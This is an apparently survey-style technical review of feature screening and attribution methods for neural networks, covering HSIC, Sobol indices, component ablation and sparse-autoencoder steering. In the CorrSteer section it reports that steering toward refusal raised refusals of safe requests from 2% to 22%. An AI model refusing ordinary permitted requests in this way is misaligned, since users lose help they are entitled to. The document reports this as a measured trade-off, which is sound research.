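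The theorem's Assumption 4 excludes the product because it requires the average *absolute* curvature, E|∂²g/∂x_k²|, to be at least a constant c > 0 for every relevant input, and the product has no curvature in x1 or x2 alone. The problem is with functions that satisfy this assumption but curve up in some places and down in others. For y = x³, the curvature is 6x, which averages zero, while its absolute value averages 4.8. The diagonal entry is E[x⁵] − E[x³] = 0.

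Lemma 2 states that the screen keeps every relevant input with high probability. Its proof treats |A_kk| as equal to E|∂²g/∂x_k²|, but the Stein formula gives only

|A_kk| = |E[∂²g/∂x_k²]| ≤ E|∂²g/∂x_k²|

Assumption 4 puts a minimum on the right-hand side, and this implies nothing about the left-hand side. The proof therefore has a gap.

One could object that x³ is not a ReLU network and that it makes the whole of A zero, which breaks the assumption that the middle matrix is invertible. A network with two hidden units avoids both objections:

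y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

With independent standard normal inputs, flipping the sign of x2 flips the sign of y, so y has zero covariance with both x1² and x2², and both diagonal entries of A are zero. The average absolute curvature is 0.56 for each input. The middle matrix is diagonal with entries 0.28 and −0.28, so it is invertible. This network meets all the stated assumptions, yet Lemma 2 fails for it. The off-diagonal entry of A is 0.56, so using its eigenvectors would have identified both inputs.

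Requiring |E[∂²g/∂x_k²]| ≥ c instead would fix this step, but the guarantee would then cover fewer functions. Du and colleagues note that their screen can't detect linear effects and recommend SIS for them. SIS would also find x³, which has a covariance of 3 with x. But both scores miss x³ − 3x, which distance correlation would detect. To detect products, one could score each input by the largest entry anywhere in its row of A. This amounts to screening pairs, which for 2,000 inputs requires estimating about two million entries.

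### Simulations and genetic data

Du and colleagues tested five nonlinear models, each with five relevant inputs among up to 5,000. With 2,000 inputs, adding the screen improved the eigenvector method. In most cases the combination also beat LassoNet and Deep Feature Selection, although the latter improved substantially as the sample grew. LassoNet was nearly perfect in the simplest model, a sum of squares. Du and colleagues ran both competitors with default settings and acknowledge that tuning might have improved their results.

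These simulations don't test the gap in the proof, because their models use squares, fourth powers and similar functions, which curve upwards almost everywhere. The model with "complex interaction terms" multiplies functions such as x1² and x2⁴ + 2x2² − 10cos(x2), but all five of its relevant inputs still have nonzero diagonal entries.

The method found fewer of the relevant inputs when neighbouring inputs were more strongly correlated. With 3,000 inputs, 2,000 samples and an estimated inverse covariance, it found all of them at a correlation of 0.2. It found 93% at 0.5 and 79% at 0.6, with almost no false selections. With 200 inputs and 5,000 samples, selecting features with this method and then fitting a network took 0.85 seconds, compared with 1.3 to 2.7 seconds for Deep Feature Selection and 8.9 to 13.2 seconds for LassoNet.

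The genetic data came from 755 people in a study of Alzheimer's disease and included more than 620,000 single-letter DNA variants (SNPs) and a score on a test of cognitive function. Du and colleagues first used plain correlation to cut the SNPs to 377. This step would probably have removed any SNP whose effect was purely nonlinear or appeared only in combination with other SNPs, before the new method was applied.

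The new method selected 24 of the 377 SNPs. LassoNet and Deep Feature Selection also selected 24 each, and each shared two SNPs with the new method. An ordinary lasso selected 27 and shared none with the new method. Du and colleagues support their selection by citing published links between several of the genes and brain disorders. This is weak evidence, because the other methods' lists contain such genes too. Only the lasso selected the SNP in TOMM40, a gene next to APOE, which is the best-known genetic risk factor for late-onset Alzheimer's.

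The formula for T(x) also assumes normal inputs, but the SNP measurements tend to cluster around three values, one for each genotype. If x has mean 0 and variance 1 but is skewed, a straight-line effect can be mistaken for curvature. For example, when y = x, the average of y(x² − 1) equals the skewness of x.

### Applying the formula to a trained network

Both methods identify which features matter in a data set. DeepFS trains a network only to rank the genes or measurements. Du and colleagues treat a network as a description of how the response arose, and they don't examine networks that have already been trained.

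An analyst could apply the Stein formula to a trained network by drawing x from a normal distribution of their choosing and using the network's output f(x) in place of y. The matrix A is then the network's average Hessian. The analyst knows Σ exactly, the output has no noise, and the sample can be as large as computing time allows. For a network with 1,000 inputs, even a million runs may be feasible, which could make the screen unnecessary.

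A nonzero entry in row k of A now proves that the network relies on input k somewhere, because otherwise the whole row would be zero. With a finite sample, the estimate must be clearly larger than its sampling error. The row can also be zero when the network does rely on input k, because positive and negative curvature can still cancel. If the network's derivatives can be computed, averaging their squares, E[(∂f/∂x_k)²], avoids this cancellation. This average is 1 for each input of x1·x2 and 27 for x³. For a ReLU network, it is zero only if the output never changes with x_k.

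All these averages describe the network's behaviour on the chosen distribution, which may differ greatly from its behaviour on real inputs. Suppose that

f(x) = x1 + 3(x1 − x2)²

and that x1 and x2 are always equal in real data. The squared term is then always zero, and the network's output is simply x1. But the diagonal of A is 6 for both inputs, entirely because of a term that never matters in practice. Giving the normal distribution a correlation of 0.99 to imitate the data doesn't change this, since the second derivatives are the same everywhere. The squared term would average only 0.06 on such inputs, but A measures how sharply the function curves, not how much the output varies.

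Sampling from a normal distribution can also miss a dependence that real data would show. If a network responds to an input only above 10, and real values often exceed 10, a sample from a standard normal distribution will almost certainly never show that response. Shifting and rescaling the distribution would fix this example, but matching the mean and covariance of real data does not reproduce its other patterns. Language models are harder still because their tokens are discrete. The analyst would have to draw normal values for the vectors that represent the tokens, and almost none of those draws would correspond to an actual token.

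## What changes when inputs or units are randomised?

Proxies do well in recorded data because the features are correlated. An analyst who has the trained network can remove those correlations by choosing at random, independently for each part of the input, whether to keep it or replace it, for example with a black patch in an image.

Suppose switch i never changes the output, whatever the other switches do. Then the output is a function of the other switches alone, and since those are independent of switch i by design, so is the output. Any dependence between a switch and the output must therefore come from that switch's effect.

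The reverse does not hold, because a switch that affects the output only in combination with others can still be independent of it, as each input bit is in XOR.

### HSIC attribution, step by step

Novello, Fel and Vigouroux built an explanation method for image classifiers on this design. It produces a heat map for a single image:

1. Divide the image into a 7 × 7 grid of 49 patches.
2. Draw p random masks, each of which keeps or hides every patch with probability 1/2.
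3. Paint the hidden patches black and run the network on each of the p masked images, recording its score for the class in question.
4. For each patch, compute the HSIC between its p switch settings and the p scores.
5. Interpolate the 49 values to the size of the image.

Step 3 takes nearly all the time, and all the patches share the same runs.

Novello and colleagues use a kernel for the switches that makes the score easy to interpret. It equals 1/2 if two settings match and −1/2 if they differ. With s = 1 for a visible patch and s = −1 for a hidden one, this is s·s′/2. If the kernel for the output were a plain product, the HSIC of a patch would be

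(average score when visible − average score when hidden)² / 8

They use a Gaussian kernel for the output instead, so the HSIC compares the two whole score distributions and can detect a patch that makes the score more variable without changing its average.

For a pair of patches i and j, they add 1 to each kernel and multiply:

(1 + s_i·s_i′/2)(1 + s_j·s_j′/2) = 1 + s_i·s_i′/2 + s_j·s_j′/2 + (s_i·s_j)(s_i′·s_j′)/4

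The constant drops out of HSIC, and the next two terms give the scores of the single patches. Subtracting those scores leaves only the last term, which measures how the output depends on the product s_i·s_j. This product is 1 if both patches are visible or both hidden, and −1 otherwise, so the method can find an XOR between two patches. The 49 patches form 1,176 pairs, but scoring them needs no further runs of the network.

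An ordinary kernel does not separate the terms in this way. Novello and colleagues give an example in which the output is 1 if x1 is low and exactly one of x2 and x3 is high. With Gaussian kernels and 10,000 samples, x2 and x3 each scored almost zero. The pair (x2, x3) scored 0.0029, but the pairs containing x1 scored 0.0136, only because x1 has its own effect. Since x1 alone scored 0.0179, subtracting the single scores gave those pairs a meaningless negative interaction. With a kernel that separates the terms, the interaction between x2 and x3 was about 100 times as large as any other.

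In a photograph of a puma, the interaction between the left and right whiskers scored 9.2, more than the highest-scoring single patch (8.2). Novello and colleagues chose this image as an illustration and note that not all images show significant interactions.

### Results on ImageNet

In 2022, Novello and colleagues tested the method on four networks with 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. They used three measures of fidelity. Deletion removes pixels in order of importance and tracks how quickly the network's score falls, so a lower result is better. Insertion adds pixels to a blank image in the same order, so a higher result is better. μFidelity hides random sets of pixels and correlates the drop in score with the total importance of the hidden pixels.

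The table gives results for ResNet50, one of the networks. All the methods query the network without using its internals. LIME and Kernel SHAP fit linear models to its outputs on altered images. RISE averages random masks, weighting each by the network's score for the masked image. The Sobol method uses variance.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | μFidelity | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
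| LIME | 0.186 | 0.472 | 0.110 | 6.5 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.185 | 0.480 | 0.104 | 4.1 |
| RISE | 0.114 | 0.554 | 0.182 | 8.4 |
| Sobol | 0.121 | 0.370 | 0.230 | 5.3 |
| HSIC, 764 runs | 0.106 | 0.470 | 0.202 | 1.0 |
| HSIC, 1,536 runs | 0.105 | 0.481 | 0.187 | 1.7 |

Among these methods, HSIC had the best Deletion score and RISE the best Insertion score on all four networks. On two of them, at least one method that uses gradients beat HSIC on Deletion. Novello and colleagues suggest that sharp heat maps score better on Deletion and spread-out ones on Insertion. The μFidelity scores have error margins of about 0.03, too wide to separate the leading methods.

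The clearest gain was in speed. The 764-run version was more than eight times as fast as RISE. On object detection, HSIC took 34 seconds per image, compared with 155 for a version of RISE and 192 for Kernel SHAP. It came first on Insertion and μFidelity in that task but last on Deletion, the reverse of its strengths on ImageNet.

### Comparisons since then

HSIC attribution has since become a baseline for newer methods, many of which search for the best set of regions instead of scoring each one from random masks. A greedy search starts with nothing visible, tries each remaining region, keeps the one that raises the score most and repeats. For 64 regions this takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 runs. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025) report in *Less is More* that their search method improves Insertion by 36% and Deletion by 40% on average over earlier methods. They also note that HSIC attribution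 depends on the grid size.

*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the fidelity of random-mask methods as only moderate. Even greedy search can miss regions that are useful only together, so the paper's method searches directly for the best set of regions of a fixed size. On questions where a model wrongly reported seeing an object, masking the image with this set corrected 94% of one model's errors and 96% of another's.

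These gains come partly from how the tests are designed. *LibraGrad* (2024) leaves masking methods out of its comparison because they in effect optimise the measures used to judge them. This objection applies most strongly to search methods. Gu and colleagues, for example, choose regions that keep the score high when everything else is hidden, which is almost what Insertion measures.

Some fidelity measures may not distinguish good methods from bad ones. *HiLRP* (2026) tested Faithfulness Correlation, a measure similar to μFidelity, on modern vision transformers. Every method's average score was between −0.07 and 0.09, well within the noise.

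Agreement between methods is another possible check. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found that the peak of an HSIC heat map nearly always fell in a high-scoring region of the RISE map. But both methods use random masks, so they could share errors.

### Screening the inputs of simulators

Engineers faced a similar problem with computer simulations long before anyone applied HSIC to image classifiers. A simulator may have dozens of uncertain inputs and take hours to run. Global sensitivity analysis draws the inputs at random from their plausible ranges and measures how much each contributes to variation in the output.

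The standard measures are Sobol indices. For an output Y and an input X_i, with X_~i standing for all the other inputs, they are

first-order index: S_i = Var(E[Y given X_i]) / Var(Y)

total index: T_i = E[Var(Y given X_~i)] / Var(Y)

The first-order index is the share of the output's variance that X_i explains alone. The total index also counts X_i's interactions, because it measures how much the output still varies once all the other inputs are known. If Y = X1 + X2·X3 with independent standard normal inputs, Var(Y) is 2 and both indices of X1 are 1/2. X2 has a first-order index of 0, because the average of Y is 0 at every value of X2, but its total index is 1/2.

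If T_i is zero, the variance of Y given the other inputs is almost surely zero, so the other inputs almost surely determine Y. When the inputs are independent, X_i still takes its full range of values while the others stay fixed, so the output almost surely does not vary with X_i. This last step can fail when the inputs are correlated. For example, if f(X) = X1 and X2 is an exact copy of X1, both total indices are zero even though f depends on X1.

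For random masks the conclusion is even stronger. Every mask has positive probability, so a total index of zero means that flipping the switch does not change the output under any mask. An HSIC of zero for a single switch guarantees much less, because it does not rule out interactions with other switches.

De Lozzo and Marrel (2014), in *New improvements in the use of dependence measures for sensitivity analysis*, explain that estimating Sobol indices takes many thousands of runs, and that the number grows in proportion to the number of inputs. They propose screening the inputs first, using HSIC or distance correlation to test whether each one is independent of the output. The same runs can be used to test every input.

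Iooss and Marrel (2019), in *Advanced methodology for uncertainty propagation in computer experiments*, applied this to a simulated loss of coolant in a nuclear reactor. The output was the peak temperature of the metal cladding around the fuel. The simulator had 27 independent uncertain inputs and was run 500 times. HSIC tests at the 10% level kept 11 inputs. Iooss and Marrel then fitted a fast statistical approximation of the simulator to those 11 and used it to estimate the Sobol indices.

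| Input | Normalised HSIC | First-order Sobol index |
|---|---|---|
| Friction between steam and water in the hot legs (pipes) | 0.39 | 59% |
| Minimum stable film temperature in the core | 0.04 | 3% |
| Friction at the steam generator inlet | 0.02 | 8% |
| Friction between water and wall at the break | 0.02 | 8% |

HSIC identified the dominant input but ranked the next three differently from the Sobol indices. Three of the 11 inputs that passed the test had first-order indices that round to zero. The 16 inputs that failed had a combined total effect of 9.7% of the variance, so they were not irrelevant as a group. Iooss and Marrel kept that effect in their approximation as extra noise.

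### HSIC with correlated inputs

Inputs are not always independent. Larsen and Alexanderian (2026), in *A new kernel-based approach for the global sensitivity analysis of models*, define HSIC versions of both indices that allow correlation:

first-order: HSIC(X_i, Y) / HSIC(X, Y)

total: 1 − HSIC(X_~i, Y) / HSIC(X, Y)

Here X stands for all the inputs together. For these to lie between 0 and 1, adding an input to a group must never lower its HSIC. Gaussian kernels don't guarantee this, since x1 scored 0.0179 alone but 0.0136 in pairs. Larsen and Alexanderian prove that this holds if one centres each Gaussian kernel, so that it averages to zero over the input's distribution, and then adds 1.

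One test uses Y = 20·X1 + 16·X2 + 12·X3 + 10·X4 + 4·X5, with normal inputs of variance 1. At the strongest setting, X5 has a correlation of 0.8 with X1, while X4 is uncorrelated with the other inputs. A version of the total Sobol index for correlated inputs makes X4 look dominant, because the other inputs can partly substitute for one another. The new total index ranks X5 above X3 and X4.

This ranking measures how strongly Y depends statistically on each input, not how much the function uses that input. X5 has a correlation of 0.58 with Y, compared with 0.25 for X4, but mostly because X5 is correlated with X1. Changing X5 alone by one unit changes Y by 4, while the same change in X4 changes Y by 10. Larsen and Alexanderian support their ranking by showing that conditioning on X5 being at its mean noticeably changes the distribution of Y, but this also narrows the likely range of X1. The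 method is therefore better for finding which measurements would reduce uncertainty about Y than for finding which inputs the function uses. Larsen and Alexanderian also report that their usual way of choosing the kernel bandwidth works less well with many inputs.

### Switching off internal components

The same design works inside a network. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) presents COAR, a method that switches off a random 5% or 10% of a network's components by setting their weights to zero. A component can be, for example, a convolutional filter, which is a small pattern detector that the network applies across an image. Each time, COAR records the margin, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other. After many repetitions on the same image, a linear regression of the margin on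 the components' on/off states gives each component a coefficient.

Because the switches are almost independent, each coefficient is close to the average margin with the component on minus the average margin with it off. COAR is therefore marginal screening of randomised switches with a linear score.

| Network | Components | Random ablations per image |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 | 50,000 |
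| ResNet-50 | 22,720 | 100,000 |
| Vision transformer | 82,944 | 200,000 |

Switching off one component at a time is simpler than switching off components at random, but it misses components that back each other up. Suppose the output is 1 as long as at least one of two components is on. Switching off either one alone changes nothing. If each is independently off 5% of the time, the average output is 1 when the first is on and 0.95 when it is off, so random ablation gives an effect of 0.05. If each is off half the time, the effect is 0.5. A component's score therefore depends on how much of the rest of the network is switched off.

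Shah and colleagues tested the coefficients by using them to predict the margin after new random ablations. On ResNet-50, the average correlation between predicted and actual margins was 0.65, compared with 0.34 for predictions based on removing components one at a time. A correlation of 0.65 means the predictions explain about 42% of the variance in the actual margins. The rest reflects interactions and errors in the coefficients.

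The coefficients were also good enough to guide edits. Switching off eight of the 22,720 filters in ResNet-50 cut its accuracy on images of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% but left its overall accuracy intact. Another test used a ResNet-18 trained on images in which a blue square often marked aeroplanes. Adding the square to other images cut accuracy on them to 37%. Switching off 25 components raised accuracy on those images to 84% and changed accuracy on images without the square by at most one percentage point. These results show that the selected components jointly affect accuracy, which a ranking of correlations in recorded activations could not establish.

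Later work addresses interactions and computing time. *ProxySPEX* (2025) switches attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, on and off in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. It fits both a lasso and a model with interactions to 5,000 random subsets of 96 heads, which takes about 2.4 hours at 1.7 seconds per subset. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) avoids fitting a new regression for every prediction. It learns a single rule that uses the model's attention weights to predict the effects of removing parts of the input, then applies it to new examples.

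### Unfamiliar inputs and replacement values

A randomised switch has a real effect on the output, but perhaps only on inputs unlike any the network saw in training. If each of 49 patches is hidden with probability 1/2, about 95% of masks hide between 18 and 31 patches. A network that needs 40 visible patches to recognise an object will almost certainly fail to recognise it in any of 1,536 masked images, and the heat map will be mostly noise. Hiding fewer patches would keep the images closer to normal but, as with the two backup components, would make redundant patches harder to detect.

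Shah and colleagues likewise point out that setting a component's weights to zero shifts the network's activations away from their usual values rather than removing the component. COAR predicts the result of that shift. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes head ablation as the strongest method available for establishing causes inside a network, but lists this shift among the complications.

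The score also depends on the replacement value. If a patch is already black, painting it black changes nothing, so its score is zero even if the network recognised the animal by its black fur. Suppose an internal unit has the value 5 on every input. Setting it to zero may change the output a great deal because later layers depend on the 5, whereas setting it to its average changes nothing. The first result shows that the network needs the constant, and the second shows that the unit carries no information about the input.

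*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) compares zeroing attention heads to replacing their outputs with averages from inputs of the opposite kind. Replacement can change the model's response even when zeroing the same heads does not, because other components can compensate for missing heads. The paper also notes that restoring a response this way does not prove those heads are sufficient on their own, since the rest of the model is still running.

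### One prediction or many

A screen of recorded data describes a whole population, while HSIC attribution and COAR each explain one prediction at a time. Repeating the 764 runs for 1,000 images takes 764,000 runs, and the analyst must still decide how to combine the results. If a component raises the margin on half the images and lowers it by the same amount on the others, its average coefficient is zero, even though it affects the margin on every image. Averaging the absolute or squared coefficients avoids this cancellation but also adds up sampling errors. For their edits, Shah and colleagues compare a component's average coefficient on the images they want to change with its average on a reference set.

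### True to the model or true to the data

Filling each gap with a realistic value helps avoid unfamiliar inputs, but it can give proxies an effect again. Take f(X) = X1 again, where X1 and X2 are standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.9. Suppose both equal 2, and X1 is hidden and replaced with the best guess from whatever is visible. The guess is 1.8 when X2 is visible and 0 when it is hidden, so the switch for X2 changes the output even though f ignores X2. The effect is real, but it comes from the filling-in, not from the network. Drawing the replacement for X1 independently of X2 would avoid this, but would also produce unlikely combinations of the two.

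Randomising inputs raises the choice between the observational and interventional versions of Shapley values, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the dispute over which to use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost all uses because the observational one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the observational version for managing risk. They object that the interventional version evaluates the model at points that never occur and can give highly correlated features implausibly large scores. Chen and colleagues, who called the interventional version "true to the model" and the observational version "true to the data", argue that neither is right in general and that the choice should depend on the application.

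The interventional version better shows what a network relies on, because only it gives X2 no credit here. The objection about impossible inputs still matters, but it concerns which inputs the analyst uses to test the network. One compromise is to change features independently but keep only realistic combinations. This works when the correlation is 0.9, since X1 and X2 often differ slightly. If X2 is always an exact copy of X1, no experiment on realistic inputs can distinguish a network that computes X1 from one that computes X2, because the two features never differ.

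## Can dependence scores find the units that drive an output?

Switching units off at random reveals what they do, but it takes many runs, and the sparse autoencoders for one small language model can have more than 400,000 latents. Researchers therefore usually start from recorded activations. They score each neuron or latent by how strongly it depends on some response, then intervene only on the highest-scoring ones. This is feature screening, although they rarely call it that. Several recent experiments have compared the resulting rankings with the interventions' effects.

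### Screening neurons with sparse probes

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text, such as whether it is in French, from a network's activations. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, allowed each probe to use at most k neurons and searched seven language models for more than 100 properties. To choose the neurons, they scored each one separately. Their scores included:

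- the mean difference, which is the neuron's average activation on text with the property minus its average on other text
- the F-statistic, which divides the variation between the two groups' means by the variation within the groups
- mutual information, which sums p(z, y)·log[p(z, y) / (p(z)·p(y))] over the values z of the neuron and y of the label, and is zero only if the two are independent.

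With two groups and n samples, the F-statistic equals (n − 2)·r² / (1 − r²), where r is the Pearson correlation between the neuron and the label. This value increases with |r|, so the F-statistic ranks neurons in the same order as SIS. The mean difference does not divide by the neuron's spread, so it favours neurons with large activations. Of these scores, only mutual information can detect every kind of dependence.

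The table gives the average F1 score of the resulting probes on new text. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found, and its maximum is 1.

| Method of choosing neurons | F1, one neuron | F1, eight neurons | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
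| Regression with a lasso penalty | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |

Ranking neurons by mutual information took about 100 times as long as ranking them by mean difference and found no better neurons. But the comparison favours the mean difference, because Gurnee and colleagues used it to cut each layer to 1,024 neurons before they applied any other score. That cut would often have removed neurons with the same average in both groups but a different spread, which mutual information could otherwise have identified.

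A high score here shows only that a neuron carries information about the text. To find out whether the network uses that information, Gurnee and colleagues set some of the neurons to zero. Removing a French neuron from the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, raised its prediction error on French text by 8%. In the largest, with about 524,000 neurons, the increase was 0.2%. Other neurons predicted a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person was alive, but removing any one of them had very little effect on the model's answers about these facts. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the network may compute the fact earlier or other neurons may duplicate it.

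### CorrSteer: correlation, then intervention

Steering means adding a multiple of some direction to a network's activations while it runs. For a latent, this is its decoder direction, the pattern of activations that the sparse autoencoder adds when the latent is active. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *CorrSteer*, use a correlation screen to decide which latents to steer with:

1. Let the model answer up to 4,000 benchmark questions. For each answer, record whether it succeeded and how active each latent was on the generated tokens, taking the highest value if there are several tokens.
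2. Compute the Pearson correlation between each latent and success.
3. In each layer, choose the latent with the highest positive correlation.
4. Steer with the chosen latents on new questions, multiplying each decoder direction by the latent's average activation on successful answers.

The method computes the correlations using only running totals of x, x², xy, y and y², where x is the latent's activation and y is success, so it stores no activations. For Gemma-2 2B, with about 16,000 latents in each of 26 layers, the whole procedure took about nine minutes on one graphics card.

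This version, CorrSteer-A, steers with one latent per layer. Another version, CorrSteer-P, first tests each of those latents by steering with it alone, and keeps it only if the steered model outperforms the unsteered one on a separate set of validation questions.

The table shows results for Gemma-2 2B, with standard deviations over five runs (three for GSM8K). The method in the last column uses mutual information to choose the latents. MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice exams, BBQ tests for social bias, and GSM8K contains math word problems. The HarmBench figure is the percentage of harmful requests that the model refuses.

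| Benchmark | No steering | CorrSteer-A | CorrSteer-P | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 52.2 ± 0.0 | 55.5 ± 0.6 | 54.7 ± 1.2 | 55.0 ± 0.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 30.4 ± 0.2 | 30.9 ± 0.2 | 30.6 ± 0.1 | 30.8 ± 0.2 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | 59.5 ± 0.2 | 62.1 ± 0.8 | 66.0 ± 2.2 | 64.8 ± 2.1 |
| HarmBench | 46.6 ± 2.8 | 73.8 ± 8.8 | 66.1 ± 20.2 | 65.4 ± 14.3 |
| GSM8K | 54.4 ± 0.4 | 40.3 ± 24.4 | 53.1 ± 0.7 | not reported |

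The correlations carry some information. When Cho and colleagues shuffled the success labels or chose latents at random, accuracy on MMLU fell to about 6%. But latents with no effect would have left accuracy at 52%, so these controls mainly show that steering with arbitrary latents damages the model and that the correlation screen avoided this.

Much of the MMLU gain may come from the format of the answers. The unsteered model sometimes gave an answer other than A, B, C or D. In one run, forcing it to choose one of those letters raised accuracy from 52.2% to 55.4% without steering, while steering raised it to 56.3%. Cho and colleagues object that steering still gave 55.1% on average after they removed the latents whose descriptions mentioned formatting or code. But those descriptions come from the text that activates a latent, so steering with a latent described as "medical" might still make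 the model more likely to answer with a letter.

The HarmBench gain came with more refusals of safe requests. In a separate test on one run, steering at normal strength raised refusals of harmful requests from 46% to 60% and refusals of safe requests from 2% to 22%. On GSM8K, CorrSteer-A lost 14 points on average, and its results varied widely between runs. Cho and colleagues attribute this to steering in the same direction at every step of a calculation. The intervention test in CorrSteer-P prevented most of the loss.

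### How many of the top latents pass the test

CorrSteer-P also provides a direct check on the ranking, because it tests the top latent of each layer separately. For the larger LLaMA-3.1 8B, the results were:

| Benchmark | Top latents that passed | Score without steering | Score with CorrSteer-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 27 of 31 | 0.7 | 15.7 |
| MMLU | 24 of 31 | 61.4 | 61.7 |
| BBQ, clear questions | 17 of 31 | 90.1 | 90.3 |
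| BBQ, ambiguous questions | 14 of 31 | 84.0 | 87.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 5 of 31 | 32.1 | 35.1 |

On Gemma-2 2B, 7 of 25 latents passed for BBQ, so a latent at the top of its layer's ranking often fails to improve performance. But the pass rate is a poor guide to how much the latents matter. On MMLU, most of them passed and the score rose by only 0.3 points, whereas the five that passed on MMLU-Pro raised that score by 3 points. A latent passes if it improves results on the validation questions at all, so one that changed a few answers at random could pass nearly half the time. For HarmBench, the validation set was about 12 prompts, or 3% of the total.

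A strong correlation did not guarantee an effect either. For refusals on Gemma-2 2B, the highest correlation in the published list is 0.78, yet steering with only the top-ranked latent left the average refusal rate at 46.6%. Some latents on that list also look unrelated to refusing. One described as responding to food and culinary experiences has a correlation of 0.75, while one described as responding to "negative sentiments or refusals" has 0.71. The automatic descriptions may be wrong, or the latents may become active because a refusal has already begun, since the model's input includes the words it has already generated. Such latents would correlate strongly with refusing without having caused it.

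Negative correlations were even less useful. When Cho and colleagues subtracted the directions of latents that were more active when the model failed, in every layer, accuracy on the clear BBQ questions fell from 75% to 12%. They point out that such latents are often inactive on correct answers, so subtracting their directions adds noise instead of removing a cause of failure.

### Correlation or mutual information?

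The mutual-information column in the CorrSteer comparison comes from SPARE. Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024) designed this method in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* for questions where the supplied text contradicts what the model learned in training. The response variable is whether the model answers from the text or from memory. SPARE keeps the latents with the highest mutual information with that choice. It then compares each latent's average activation in the two cases to determine which behaviour the latent is associated with, and adds or removes activation accordingly. On Gemma-2 9B, it edited fewer than 0.05% of the latents in six layers.

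Cho and colleagues adapted SPARE to use activations on generated tokens, as CorrSteer does. They conclude that correlation selects better latents. However, most of the differences are within one standard deviation, and SPARE beat CorrSteer-A on the ambiguous BBQ questions.

Mutual information can detect dependence that correlation misses, but steering may not be able to use it. Suppose a latent always equals 1 when the model succeeds, and equals 0 or 2 with equal probability when it fails. The latent completely determines success, so its mutual information with success is as high as possible. But its average is 1 in both cases, so its correlation with success is 0, and SPARE's comparison of averages would give no direction in which to push it. Since steering pushes a latent in one direction, a score that detects only linear trends may miss little that steering could use.

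Later work applies correlation screens to related tasks. For example, to improve calibration, *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) correlates latents with the part of a model's correctness that its stated confidence does not explain.

The score that works best also varies by model. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) compared four ways of choosing latents to steer the sentiment of a text. Mutual information had the highest success rate on Llama-2 7B (66%) and the lowest on Gemma-2 2B (44%).

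### What activates a latent and what the latent does

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that researchers often choose latents by the wrong property. They start by listing the 20 tokens that each latent's decoder direction promotes most, according to the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores. They then compute two scores for each latent:

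- The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the latent that also appear on its list.
- The output score comes from an intervention. Arad and colleagues amplify the latent while the model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and measure how much the probability of the leading token on the list rises, with a discount if the token still ranks low.

One latent in layer 8 of Gemma-2 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is 0.000005. Amplifying it slightly did nothing, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced fluent sentences about hair.

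Arad and colleagues sampled 100 latents from every layer of two Gemma-2 models and rarely found one with both a high input score and a high output score. Latents in early layers mostly had high input scores, those in late layers mostly had high output scores, and few in the middle layers scored high on either.

Discarding latents with an output score below 0.01 removed about 60% of them and made steering more successful, while discarding the same number at random did not help. This test is somewhat circular, because it counts how often the steered text contains tokens from the same list that defines the output score. The AxBench benchmark is a fairer test because a separate language model grades the steered text. In Arad and colleagues' runs on two layers of Gemma-2 9B, filtering raised the AxBench score from 0.29 to 0.55 on one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 on the other. The filtered scores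 are roughly three times the 0.19 and 0.14 that AxBench originally reported for latents, but part of that difference comes from the set-up. Asking the model for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

### Reordering the list

If a score ranked latents correctly by their effect on the output, replacing high-ranked latents with lower-ranked ones should make steering worse. Liu and colleagues tested this with sets of 100 latents. They kept the top 50 and drew the other 50 at random from ranks 51 to 150, so about a quarter of the original set changed each time. Over 32 draws, some of the new sets steered better than the original top 100.

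This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the best of 32 noisy results can beat the original by luck. A clearer sign of a problem is that as the number of latents used for steering rose from 100 to 1,500, success typically rose at first and then levelled off or fell. Liu and colleagues still treat the scores as a coarse but informative filter. Their method keeps the top-ranked latents and adds others with similar decoder directions, since a sparse autoencoder often splits one concept across several latents. On Llama-2 7B, with latents initially ranked by mean difference, this raised the success rate for removing toxic language from 81% to 85%.

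*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used mutual information to select latents in two layers of Gemma-2 9B, then steered with each one separately on 200 examples. Most had weak effects, but a few worked better than the whole set combined. In layer 30, the most useful latent ranked fairly low.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the weak latents are often by-products. A latent in an earlier layer may activate both a latent that changes the answer and several that do not, so that all of them correlate with the answer. In feature screening, these by-products would be called proxies. To find the important latents, they amplify each candidate, record which other latents become more active, and favour those that many candidates activate. On Gemma-2 9B, this left eight latents, and across three models the method was 18%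 more accurate on average than the best method that steers with a large set. They also steered more strongly with the few remaining latents, so the choice of latents may not account for the whole gain.

### Comparing dependence with measured effects

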